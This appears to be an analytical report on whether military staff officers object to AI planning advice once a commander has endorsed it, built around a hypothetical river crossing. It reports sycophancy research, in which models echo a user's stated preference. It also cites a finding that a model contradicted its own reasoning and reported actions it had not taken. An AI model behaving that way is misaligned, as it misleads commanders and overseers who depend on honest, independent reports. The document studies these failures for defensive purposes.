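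A persona such as D6.1 makes this even harder. Suppose it sets the criteria for the crossing and gives speed double weight, which is enough to rank the bridge first. An officer who disputes that weighting seems to be disputing the commander's priorities, although the commander may never have seen the criteria. The sensible response is to ask whether the commander has approved them. In a busy headquarters that question can also sound like a challenge, and the executive officer who would normally answer it may have built the persona.

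The officer will also find the tool harder to question than a colleague. An operations officer who recommends the bridge can say when they last saw it, from how far away, and whether a heavier convoy once crossed something similar. A good questioner also learns from any hesitation in the answers. The tool can list its sources, which the officer should check, but it has no experience of river crossings and may state a guess as fluently as a measurement. The captains at Fort Polk called this "hidden confidence" and considered it the most dangerous fault they saw.

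Asking the tool for its reasons is of limited help, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the answer. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 on conversations typical of real use. The model sometimes made claims to users that its own written reasoning contradicted. It also fabricated facts and citations, and reported actions it had not taken. People also give reasons that are not their real ones, but staff members usually know which colleagues do this and on which subjects. With a tool, it is better to check the evidence than the explanation. For example, if the plan depends on a bridge survey, the engineer can look up the survey.

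The commander also says the tool has been right all month, while the objection concerns one bridge on one night. The commander's claim and the objection can both be correct. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of every 100 plans from the tool are sound, and that the logistics officer objects to 8 of the 10 bad plans and mistakenly to 9 of the 90 sound ones. The tool is then right in only 9 of the 17 cases where the officer objects, or about 53 percent. The 90 percent figure is accurate, but it covers all the plans, including the many that nobody had a reason to question.

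A general success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models of the time invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models have improved, but a month of good target lists would still be weak evidence that a tool can estimate fuel use on a muddy road.

All this takes time, and a main reason for buying the tool was to save time. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because the recommendations leave less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Fort Polk captains wanted staffs to spend the hours they saved on thinking, but a commander could just as easily use them to start the crossing earlier.

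### Can a commander get their own opinion back?

Suppose the commander types, "I've settled on the bridge. Is it the better crossing?" and gets back a yes with four reasons. The commander forwards the reasons to the staff as the tool's assessment. The staff now appears to have two opinions in favour of the bridge, but the tool's answer may only reflect the preference the commander typed in.

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a language model's tendency to agree with the views its user has expressed. One cause is that developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

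*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement, covering 106 models, many of them from this year. Parikh asked each model about 20 personal choices, such as what to name a cat or which job to take, and allowed only yes or no answers. He asked about both options in every pair so that a model's own preference would cancel out. When asked a neutral question, such as whether Luna was the better name, models said yes 48 percent of the time on average. When the user first said "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose by 24 percentage points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

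Many newer models agree less often when the user writes "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asks neutrally, but other wording can have the opposite effect. Agreement from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna fell by 28 points with "right?" and rose by 48 with "I've settled on it". A commander who tests the tool with a leading question could easily conclude that the user's opinion doesn't sway its answers, then state a decision and receive agreement.

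A question about cat names is very different from a decision about a river crossing, and a one-word answer leaves a model no room to express doubt. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) used a task closer to staff work. It gave fourteen models invented data on hospital prices before and after a merger, with a correct answer built into the numbers. Some prompts also hinted at the result the user hoped for, without claiming that it was true. The models most likely to reach the right answer from a neutral prompt were often the ones whose conclusions changed most when the hint was added. If the same holds for military tools, the most accurate model a headquarters can buy may also be the one most sensitive to what its commander wants.

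It is less clear whether a commander's rank adds to the effect. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found that three small models followed misleading hints on medical questions more when the supposed source was more expert. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that models generally yielded more to users who claimed authority, though in GPT-5.4, the newest model it discusses, claimed expertise mattered mainly when the model was already uncertain. By contrast, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a stated opinion reliably produced sycophancy and claimed expertise made almost no difference. Keeping the commander's preference out of the prompt is therefore more important than hiding the commander's rank.

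These tests are all civilian. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. It covered tactics, the law of war, missing or contradictory intelligence, and small models under time pressure, but not whether a model changes its plan to suit the commander. Kwik (2025) addresses sycophantic military AI in *Digital Yes-Men*. He argues that it would worsen commanders' existing biases in the short term and lead whole organisations to trust the tools too much in the long term, but his paper is theoretical and reports no measurements.

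Sycophancy matters more because users often cannot spot it. Stanford University (2026) described an experiment in which participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as objective equally often. One likely reason is that the models rarely wrote that the user was right and instead expressed agreement in neutral, academic language. Cheng (2025) also found that people trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The logistics officer is in a worse position than the participants because the officer sees only the answer, not what the commander typed.

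Repeated agreement can also make a commander much more certain without adding any knowledge. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from what they are given. Suppose the commander starts out 60 percent sure that the bridge is the better choice, which is odds of 3 to 2. The tool supplies three facts, each twice as likely to turn up if the bridge is better than if it is not. Each fact doubles the odds, which reach 24 to 2, or 92 percent. That increase is justified if the facts are a fair sample, but if the tool picked them because they favoured the bridge, the commander should be no more certain than before.

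The commander might even ask the AI tool about the objector. TechTarget warned that a business executive can describe a colleague as obstructive and ask a model how to handle the situation. The model has no information about the meetings or the executive's own conduct, and its answer may support the description in objective-sounding language. A brigade commander who does this after an irritating briefing could come away with a well-written case against the logistics officer.

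*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found almost no sycophancy when users asked a plain question. Sycophancy rose when users made a statement, and rose further as they sounded more certain. Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The study tested only three models, all from 2025 or earlier. Parikh's result also suggests that adding a question may not be enough once the user has stated a preference, because "I've settled on Luna" came before a question and still drew agreement. The commander should therefore leave the preference out and ask, "Which crossing is better for an armoured brigade, and why?" Better still, a staff officer who does not know the commander's preference could ask. The staff should see the prompt as well as the answer.

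D6.1 is a special case because Eads built it to reproduce the judgment of his commander, Neal. It may be useful for predicting what Neal will ask at a briefing. But its favorable assessment of a plan is evidence only that Neal would probably like the plan, not that the plan is sound.

*Bullshit & Botshit* (Wavell Room, 2025), by a British naval doctor and ethicist, compares AI tools with deferential staff officers and argues that the two need different treatment. Commanders can make it safer for people to speak up, but a model has no fear to remove, so its users have to verify its output. The article also argues that a commander whose certainty comes from AI needs more challenge from the staff than one who is merely confident, and later evidence supports this view.

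### Could a tool make candor easier?

An AI tool can also help the person who objects. The logistics officer could use one to produce fuel figures, a timetable and a draft order for the ford within an hour, so that option need not be rejected for lack of detail. In the staff college exercise, one medical service officer used AI to produce guidance on intelligence and artillery that would normally need several specialists. But an officer who relies on a tool outside their own field may not notice its mistakes. Thad Weist, the instructor who described the exercise, warned that heavy reliance on AI could produce long but shallow documents.

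An AI tool can be sycophantic toward the objector too. If the logistics officer writes "I think the ford is better", the model may well agree, and the officer will bring to the briefing an impressive paper that deserves no more trust than the commander's. But if the staff sees that the same tool recommended the bridge to the commander and the ford to the logistics officer, they at least learn that its answer depends on who is asking.

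A tool can also raise points that nobody wants to raise in person. At Fort Polk, the brigade's executive officer had an AI tool generate awkward questions and took them into a staff meeting, so no captain had to be the one who doubted the plan. One question was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026), written by two staff college instructors in Small Wars Journal, goes further and proposes an AI "Chief Skeptic" that would demand evidence, put numbers on vague assurances and test rival explanations. Srivatsan (2026), writing about Indian defence planning, similarly calls for AI systems that reward dissent.

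Nobody has yet tested the Chief Skeptic proposal in a headquarters. The Wavell Room article expresses doubt that AI could ever be the awkward junior soldier who is right when everyone else is wrong. That goes a little too far, since the tool at Fort Polk did produce useful awkward questions, but only because a senior officer had asked for them. A commander who doesn't want such questions can choose not to ask for them, or can stop reading them. A list of twelve machine-made questions is also easier to ignore than one worried engineer, who can come back after the meeting with a photograph.

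The strongest argument for trusting the tool is that it may be right more often than the person objecting. Allen and Peterson cite recent studies in which language models outperformed people at strategic tasks, and the models have improved since. Suppose the tool improves until 990 of every 1,000 plans are sound, and the logistics officer judges plans as well as before. The officer still catches 8 of the 10 bad plans but now objects by mistake to 99 sound ones, so only 8 of 107 objections are right. After 99 mistaken objections, the commander will probably have stopped listening, and a reasonable officer may have stopped objecting.

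Yet those 107 objections still include 8 of the 10 plans that would have failed. If someone can check an objection in ten minutes, checking all of them takes about 18 hours over 1,000 plans, which is worthwhile if a failed plan would kill people. The officer can help by explaining what information the tool lacked, because "I don't trust it" gives the commander nothing to check. For example, the officer could say that it rained upstream last night and the plan uses yesterday's survey of the bridge.

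## Do people contradict AI advice that a superior has endorsed?

People judging a question alone contradict AI advice fairly often. They probably do so less when a superior who controls their pay or prospects wants them to follow it, but there is less evidence for this. Each of the most relevant experiments reproduces only part of the brigade commander's briefing, where someone in authority vouches for a tool and a subordinate who disagrees has to say so aloud.

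Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject the advice in favour of one's own judgment, despite good reason to think the machine is more reliable. The same staff can make both errors, for example by accepting a bad fuel estimate and dismissing a sound warning about a bridge.

### What superiors reward

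Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran the experiment closest to the logistics officer's problem, reported in Workplace Journal (2025). An AI model made a recommendation, and a decision-maker either followed it or relied on their own judgment. A manager then set the decision-maker's bonus. Some managers saw all the recommendations, while others saw only one or none.

According to a press release on ResponseSource, managers paid smaller bonuses to people who went against the AI's advice, even when those people had shown better judgment and got a better outcome. Decision-makers then relied on the AI because they feared the penalty, and their decisions got worse.

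This result gives subordinates a reason to stay silent. If it holds in a brigade, the logistics officer could argue for the ford, turn out to be right, and still get a less favourable performance report. But the press release doesn't give the size of the penalty or the number of participants. The participants also made the final decision themselves, whereas a staff officer only advises, and a commander may resent advice less than being overruled.

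Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, tested a superior's influence more directly and found little. They asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being new at a consulting firm and unsure how to write a market report. In the story, the newcomer notices how either the manager or colleagues usually do such work, which is with an AI tool or with help from a senior analyst. The newcomer then chooses the tool or the analyst, and the client dislikes the report. Participants rated their regret from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages for the versions in which the manager set the example.

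| What the manager usually did | Regret after using the AI tool | Regret after asking the analyst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the AI tool | 4.01 | 3.42 |
| Asked the analyst | 4.30 | 3.28 |

Newcomers who asked a human analyst even though their manager usually used AI regretted it only slightly more than those whose manager also preferred the analyst. Across the whole sample, that difference was not statistically significant. Whether the manager or colleagues set the example also made no significant difference.

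These results are mildly encouraging for the logistics officer, but the manager in the story only used the tool. Kornowicz and colleagues deliberately left out any sign that the manager approved or disapproved of other people's choices, whereas a commander's endorsement signals approval. Regret over an imagined failure is also a poor predictor of whether someone would object in a meeting.

A superior can also endorse a tool without praising it. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes an experiment that Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group published in July 2026. Human resources and finance managers reviewed an AI system's work less carefully when they thought of it as a coworker instead of software. The AI in that experiment was a supposed subordinate, whereas the 2nd Cavalry Regiment's persona D6.1 has the regimental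 commander's call sign, so staff officers may be even more reluctant to correct its work.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers studying at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more for strategic decisions when its use was non-lethal and precise, when humans kept some control, and when international bodies supervised it. Lushenko disputes the idea that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. He also expects leaders' norms to strongly affect whether subordinates adopt AI, but he bases this on earlier research and his survey did not test it.

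### Who takes the blame?

In an online experiment reported in *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch found that managers taking advice cared more about sharing responsibility than about accuracy, whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

When a commander has endorsed a tool, a staff officer who goes along with it shares responsibility with the commander and the rest of the staff. Suppose the logistics officer says nothing and the tanks run out of fuel. The tool recommended the bridge, the commander vouched for the tool, and the whole staff agreed, so nobody is likely to single out the logistics officer. If the officer objects and the tanks arrive with fuel to spare, the officer alone was wrong. The bonus experiment suggests that even an officer who objects and is right may not gain much.

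In the consulting story, participants blamed technology less than they blamed people, which increased their regret when they had relied on AI. Some of those who asked the analyst when AI was the norm pointed to the analyst's failings. Because software is harder to blame, the commander's endorsement is mostly what protects an officer who stays silent.

In medicine, observers can also think less of a professional for using AI. Kornowicz and colleagues cite research in which patients trusted physicians less if they used computer-aided diagnosis than if they consulted a colleague or decided alone. In a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, physicians judged peers who relied on generative AI to have weaker clinical skills. These findings favour someone who objects to AI advice, but in both cases the observers had not chosen the tool, whereas a superior may have.

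### How often do people follow a machine's mistakes?

In the best-known security experiment, from 2022, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

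People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 percent for people with moderate knowledge and experience and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

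Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds both hid more of the aircraft and shortened the time limit, so the effect of time pressure alone cannot be isolated.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The error rates below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

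| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch on correct AI advice, as a share of rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful for a headquarters because it covers only the rounds with wrong advice. Cadets gave in to that advice about one time in twelve, and civilians between one time in six and one in five.

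Kahn and colleagues interpret the third row as algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Their figure for aversion is probably too high. They say the AI contradicted the participant in the rounds they counted. But 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, would have received advice in about 524 easy rounds, and the researchers counted 516. They therefore seem to have included rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's own answer. If so, cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as averse to algorithms.

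Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets did better because of West Point's training, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice once the researchers controlled for group. Timing may also have mattered, because the civilians took the test three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that an adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested, but it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a human or an AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) similarly shows, using data from an earlier experiment, that civilians changed their beliefs by about the same amount when identical advice was labeled as human or AI. A commander who says the tool has been right all month is also telling the staff how reliable it is, and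 they have more reason to believe their commander than the cadets had to believe a line in a survey.

Professional experience gives only limited protection against wrong AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of teaching decisions, experienced tutors misjudged 66 percent of cases that carried a wrong AI label, compared with 75.5 percent for ordinary online participants. When the AI gave written reasoning instead of a label, the tutors had no significant advantage. An engineer might likewise reject a bare claim that a bridge will bear a tank but accept a well-written explanation.

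AI advice can also suppress people's doubts before they form an objection. In the fourth study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 876 people answered questions, and some of them saw AI advice automatically. When nothing was at stake, the advice cut "I don't know" responses by 33 percentage points and correct answers by 20 points. Raising the stakes reduced the drop in correct answers to about 13 points but did not make people significantly more willing to say they didn't know.

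In a headquarters, an engineer who reads in the tool's plan that the bridge will hold may therefore never notice that nobody has checked.

### Two exercises at the Army War College

Staff officers accepted an AI tool's plan in one exercise and rejected its advice in another, both at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025 (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026, *AI Command and Staff*). The tool was Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

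On 18 July, students on a course for theater army staffs, which direct the Army's forces across a region, played a game about the Pacific. The organisers had at first discouraged the team from using AI because of problems in earlier exercises. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the players asked Donovan, an AI tool, for a solution. Its plan ignored limits on resources but looked sound, and the team built on it.

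Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised they lacked the resources for the plan, but one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change course and, according to Wilcox and Metcalf, nearly lost the game as a result.

Wilcox and Metcalf treat the episode as a case of automation bias, and the player's remark supports that reading because it came after the flaw was discovered. But the team found the mistake without help. It had trouble acting on the discovery because half an hour of work already depended on the plan and "the machine said so" still counted as an argument. Wilcox and Metcalf do not mention any commander vouching for Donovan. If one had, the player could also have cited the commander's trust in it.

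In the other exercise, on 1 July, Army officers training as strategists drafted an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's initial recommendation. The two cases may differ because officers have their own opinions about how strongly to retaliate against China, whereas few people can tell at a glance whether a plan has enough ships or fuel.

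The lead facilitator also noticed that the students' proposals did not address Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. Wilcox and Metcalf add that Donovan did not mention it either, which they attribute to the way language models reason. That explanation is unconvincing, since the students missed Taiwan too, and much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o. Still, the episode suggests that a staff shouldn't rely on its tool to identify what everyone in the room has overlooked.

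Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. They report one remark by one player, but not how many recommendations the teams accepted or rejected.

### Why do other people ignore good advice?

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting tool. According to the abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the two experiments instead found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Adding explanations to the tool's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

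Civilian professionals vary widely in how often they follow a system's recommendations. IESE, a Spanish business school, cites a consumer electronics firm whose managers overrode their system more than 80 percent of the time. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70 percent of the time, and other studies in which judges often overrode such recommendations. According to an audit cited in People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, Spanish police officers accepted 95 percent of the scores from a tool that rates the risk of repeated domestic violence. That could mean the tool is very good or that the officers have stopped judging for themselves.

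Contradicting a tool isn't valuable in itself. Research on American courts found that 90 percent of judges did worse than an algorithm in the cases where they overrode it.

Some people reject good advice to protect their reputations. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to sort images with help from an AI, and offered the best performers more work at double the pay. An evaluator reviewed everyone's accuracy. For some workers, the evaluator also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's recommendation.

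Workers whose reliance on AI was visible adopted its answers in 26.2 percent of cases instead of 30.5 percent, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. They knew the evaluator had been told to consider only how accurate they would be on the same task, but they still worried that using the AI would make them seem unsure of their own judgment. Almog's companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), found a similar drop when participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and the observers' opinions did not affect their pay.

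The workers had good reason to worry, because when Almog later had some of them rate one another, they marked people down slightly more for adopting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong. Weitzner (2024) had already used a mathematical model to explain why this could happen, in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*. Less skilled workers have worse information of their own and so more reason to follow an algorithm, so following it can make a worker look less skilled.

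Almog's workers feared looking too dependent on AI, while the decision-makers in the bonus experiment feared looking disobedient. The results are compatible if both groups were trying to do what their evaluator would respect. A staff officer may not know whether the commander would respect questioning an AI tool or accepting it. An endorsement removes that doubt, so an officer who might have questioned the tool to show independence now has reason to accept it to show loyalty. This is an inference, because no single experiment compared the two situations, but it would explain why an officer who is sceptical of AI in general might accept a particular tool that the commander likes.

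It probably also matters whether people give their own answer before they see the AI's. Participants in the aircraft experiment and Almog's study did, so they had a position to defend. The War College team started from Donovan's plan, as a brigade staff does when the commander opens the meeting with the tool's recommendation.

How wary people are of AI advice also depends on what it recommends. An officer who approves a strike may kill civilians, and the Israeli participants were most wary when that danger was high. Choosing the bridge looks like a routine planning decision, although a brigade that runs out of fuel there may lose many soldiers. Officers may therefore be less suspicious of the tool's crossing plan than of its target list.

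### Would the results hold in a headquarters short of time?

Time pressure probably makes people object less often and with poorer judgment. A commentary published by the Modern War Institute argues that overriding an algorithm at the last moment is the least reliable way to fix its errors in combat, because people then have little time and incomplete information.

Crews under pressure have both rejected correct information from automated systems and relied too heavily on systems that failed. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. In 2003, failures in Patriot missile batteries' automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the Army's habit of defaulting to automated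 settings made those accidents more likely.

An AI's good record can make people less likely to question it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Dell'Acqua's explanation, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, is that the better an AI seems, the less reason its human overseers have to make an effort. The brigade commander's remark that the tool has been right all month may be true and still persuade the staff to stop checking.

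The aircraft experiments reproduce the time pressure of a headquarters but not its social pressure. Participants changed or kept their answers privately, and no superior had said which answer to prefer. The cadets' results are good evidence that young officers can spot a machine's error in seconds if they can see the information that reveals it. The results give little indication of whether a captain would then contradict a colonel. Officers planning a river crossing also seldom have a picture to check the AI's advice against.

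The bonus experiment, by contrast, captures the superior's power to punish, but an army's rewards come more slowly and are much larger than a laboratory bonus. Because so much of an officer's career depends on a few evaluation reports, fear of punishment probably matters at least as much in a brigade as it did in the experiment.

Kahn and colleagues also point out that an organisation can create excessive trust by instructing its people to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. For example, researchers could give several staffs the same flawed plan from an AI tool and have the commander endorse it in half of them. If each officer also wrote down any doubts privately before the discussion, the researchers could tell whether endorsement stops people from noticing the flaw or only from mentioning it.

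## How do the rules on candor apply when a commander endorses an AI recommendation?

A commander's endorsement of an AI recommendation barely changes the formal rules on candor. The staff still owes the commander independent advice, because endorsing a recommendation is not the same as choosing a course of action. This is an inference from general rules, since the American manuals that contain them date from 2014 and 2019, before headquarters had tools like ChatGPT.

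### What do the existing rules require?

Under paragraph 1-20 of the U.S. Army's 2019 manual, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so a brigade commander answers for the choice of crossing even if a tool suggested it. In 2026, a Pentagon official similarly placed responsibility for lawful use of AI with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That phrase covers a captain who writes the prompt, a major who forwards the answer and a colonel who approves the plan. The Army's older rule makes it clearer that the colonel has to explain a failed crossing to the division.

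British policy spreads responsibility further. The main British policy on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. Paragraphs 56 to 58 keep humans accountable for how the armed forces use AI, but do not place that responsibility on the operator alone. They also require a clear statement of who is ultimately accountable in each agreed context of use.

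*AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a training case produced with the ministry's science laboratory, applies these principles to a tool that recommends plans. In its worst-case scenario, a commander approves a strike based on flawed data about where civilians are. The developer shares responsibility for the system, but the commander remains ultimately accountable for the decision. So a brigade commander can't excuse a collapsed bridge by saying that the tool recommended it. The staff's failure to object is not a much better excuse if the commander's own praise for the plan kept them quiet.

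Staff officers can use the tool's output in their advice, but they still have a duty to advise. An officer who forwards a tool's answer unchanged has not given the independent recommendation that paragraph 2-19 of the 2014 staff manual called for. The duty in paragraph 2-12 to check whether a conclusion is justified applies to a machine's conclusion as well as a colleague's.

Paragraph 42 of the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 puts "advice" from an AI in quotation marks. It recommends identifying other sources of the same information, and where they come from, to understand how much the AI may be influencing its user. For the river crossing, that might mean finding a bridge survey that did not reach the commander through the tool.

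Independent advice can agree with the tool. An engineer who agrees with it gives the commander a second opinion only after examining the survey, not by just reading the tool's paragraph aloud.

A commander usually endorses a recommendation well before making a decision. A commander who says, "The tool has been right all month, and I like the bridge," has expressed confidence and a preference but not a decision, so the question is still open. But captains are used to reading a colonel's preferences, and some will start writing the bridge order. In a hurried headquarters they may be right, since the commander may have decided early. Anyone who is unsure can ask, "Have you decided on the bridge, or should we still work up the ford?" A commander who has decided should say so, because the staff can then stop comparing crossings and start on the fuel tables.

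Once the commander has decided, the staff supports the plan regardless of who or what proposed it, but new information still reopens the question. Running the tool again is a borderline case. Suppose an officer asks the same question an hour later and the tool now recommends the ford instead of the bridge. Conditions at the river have not changed, but the tool has given inconsistent answers, and the officer should tell the commander if trust in the tool was a reason for choosing the bridge.

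Software updates matter for the same reason. The Pentagon wants to adopt new models within 30 days of their release, so a month of good recommendations may have come from a model that the brigade no longer uses. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, suggests flagging targets recommended by a recently updated model. The flag would require fuller documentation and could trigger a review, but it would not stop a strike. A planning staff could easily flag recommendations for a crossing in the same way.

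Once the brigade commander endorses an AI recommendation, it becomes the commander's order, and subordinate commanders apply the usual test for departing from an order. If a battalion finds the bridge down, the same test applies whether a major or an AI system first suggested the order.

### Where is policy silent?

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, offers the staff little help. Reissued in 2023, it requires designers of such weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the U.S. Department of Defense's summary. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover tools that present commanders with ranked courses of action. They think policymakers neglected these tools because a human still makes the final choice. In their view, the tool has often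 narrowed that choice before the human sees it.

President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, so anyone who cites the 2023 text should check whether it is still in force. *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a summary by the Russian outlet Life.ru of Bloomberg reporting from June, also describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that covers AI's role in choosing targets. American doctrine therefore addresses some uses of AI, but it leaves a gap on ordinary planning and, above all, on what a staff should do after the commander has praised the tool.

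The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, intends to use AI for such planning. Its January 2026 strategy lists a project to build AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026), a range that easily includes a brigade's river crossing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors, describes a strategy that focuses on speed but also makes the objectivity of AI models a primary criterion for buying them. That criterion could help the staff if buyers take objectivity to include not agreeing with whatever the user prefers. It would not settle whether the staff are entitled to see what the commander typed, or who has to check a fact that came only from the tool.

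British policy goes further. JSP 936 specifically includes tools that help to develop courses of action (paragraph 11) and requires anyone who uses AI to produce a document to say so (paragraph 40), so the engineer should at least know that AI was used in the bridge plan. The policy exempts common office software when the risk from its output is low. A comparison of two crossings doesn't qualify, because a bad plan could put a tank in the river, but an officer who uses an ordinary office assistant for it might assume that it does.

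Under paragraph 67, the most useful one for an objector, defence organisations must create a culture in which people of any rank "feel safe to discuss potential issues with an AI system". The Ministry of Defence defines "must" as compulsory, so this is a firmer commitment than the "should" in its guide to constructive challenge. However, the paragraph concerns problems with the system. An engineer who points out that the tool used an old survey is clearly raising such a problem. A logistics officer who accepts the tool's facts but thinks fuel matters more than speed is probably not, and has to rely on the guide to constructive challenge.

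JSP 936 is also partly aspirational, and its cover note describes many of the requirements as an "aiming point" because the ministry was still developing the supporting tools. The ministry committed to reviewing the policy at least every two years, which set a deadline of November 2026 for reviewing the November 2024 version.

Some allies have even less guidance. According to The Cove, Australia adopted principles for military AI in March 2026 but has not published an operational standard for commanders who receive AI-generated targets. In the article's hypothetical example, an officer has ninety seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's model and has to ask the legal officer over the radio whether to apply the ally's standard or their own.

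### The engineer's doubt about the bridge

Suppose an armoured brigade has to cross a river by dawn. In the evening, its AI tool recommends the northern bridge. The commander reads the plan and tells the staff that the tool has been right all month and the bridge looks good. The engineer notices that the plan depends on a survey from April, which rated the bridge strong enough for tanks. The river flooded in June. Fast water can scour away the riverbed around a bridge's piers, and the April survey can't show whether that happened.

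Following the British guide to challenge, the engineer might say:

"Ma'am, before we compare the crossings, I have a concern about the bridge. The plan relies on a survey from April. The river flooded in June, and I can't find an inspection since then. If the flood washed out the bed around the piers, the bridge could carry trucks and still fail under a tank. It's clearly the faster route if it's sound. May I have thirty minutes for the reconnaissance troop to measure the depth at the piers? If the bed matches the survey, I'm content with the bridge."

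Saying this takes about half a minute. It is courteous, gives a reason with evidence, and comes while the plan is still easy to change, as the guide asks. It also doesn't question the commander's judgment of the tool, so she can agree to the check without conceding that she was wrong to praise the tool, which may have been right on every earlier plan. The engineer offers a way to settle the question but no alternative crossing, and the guide doesn't require one.

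The commander might reply:

"Thank you. I hadn't noticed the date. I like the bridge, but I haven't decided. Take the thirty minutes, and the rest of us will keep working on the ford. Has anyone else found something in this plan that predates the flood?"

Her second and third sentences undo most of the endorsement's harm because everyone now knows that the question is open. After the first objection, her last sentence prompts people to look for other problems, and the logistics officer may remember that the tool's travel times also predate the flood.

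She may have good grounds to refuse. The guide then asks her to explain:

"I can't give you the thirty minutes. If the enemy sees soldiers measuring the river at that bridge, they'll know where we're coming. I accept the risk, and I'll move the bridging company up behind the lead battalion in case you're right. If you hear anything new about those piers, call me directly."

American doctrine would not require this explanation, but it takes only fifteen seconds, and the engineer learns from it what would justify raising the matter again. One example would be a drone picture, taken for another purpose, that shows a pier leaning.

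The worst reply would be "I'm sure the tool has accounted for that." It may have, but the way to find out is to look in the plan for a source dated after June, not to ask the tool.

### How much is the objection worth?

A commander whose endorsement discourages objections loses useful warnings, even if most of the objections would have been wrong. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10 of every 100 plans from the tool have a serious flaw, and that the engineer objects to 6 of these and, by mistake, to 9 of the 90 sound plans. Only 6 of the 15 objections are right, but a plan that draws an objection has a 40 percent chance of being flawed, compared with 10 percent for plans overall.

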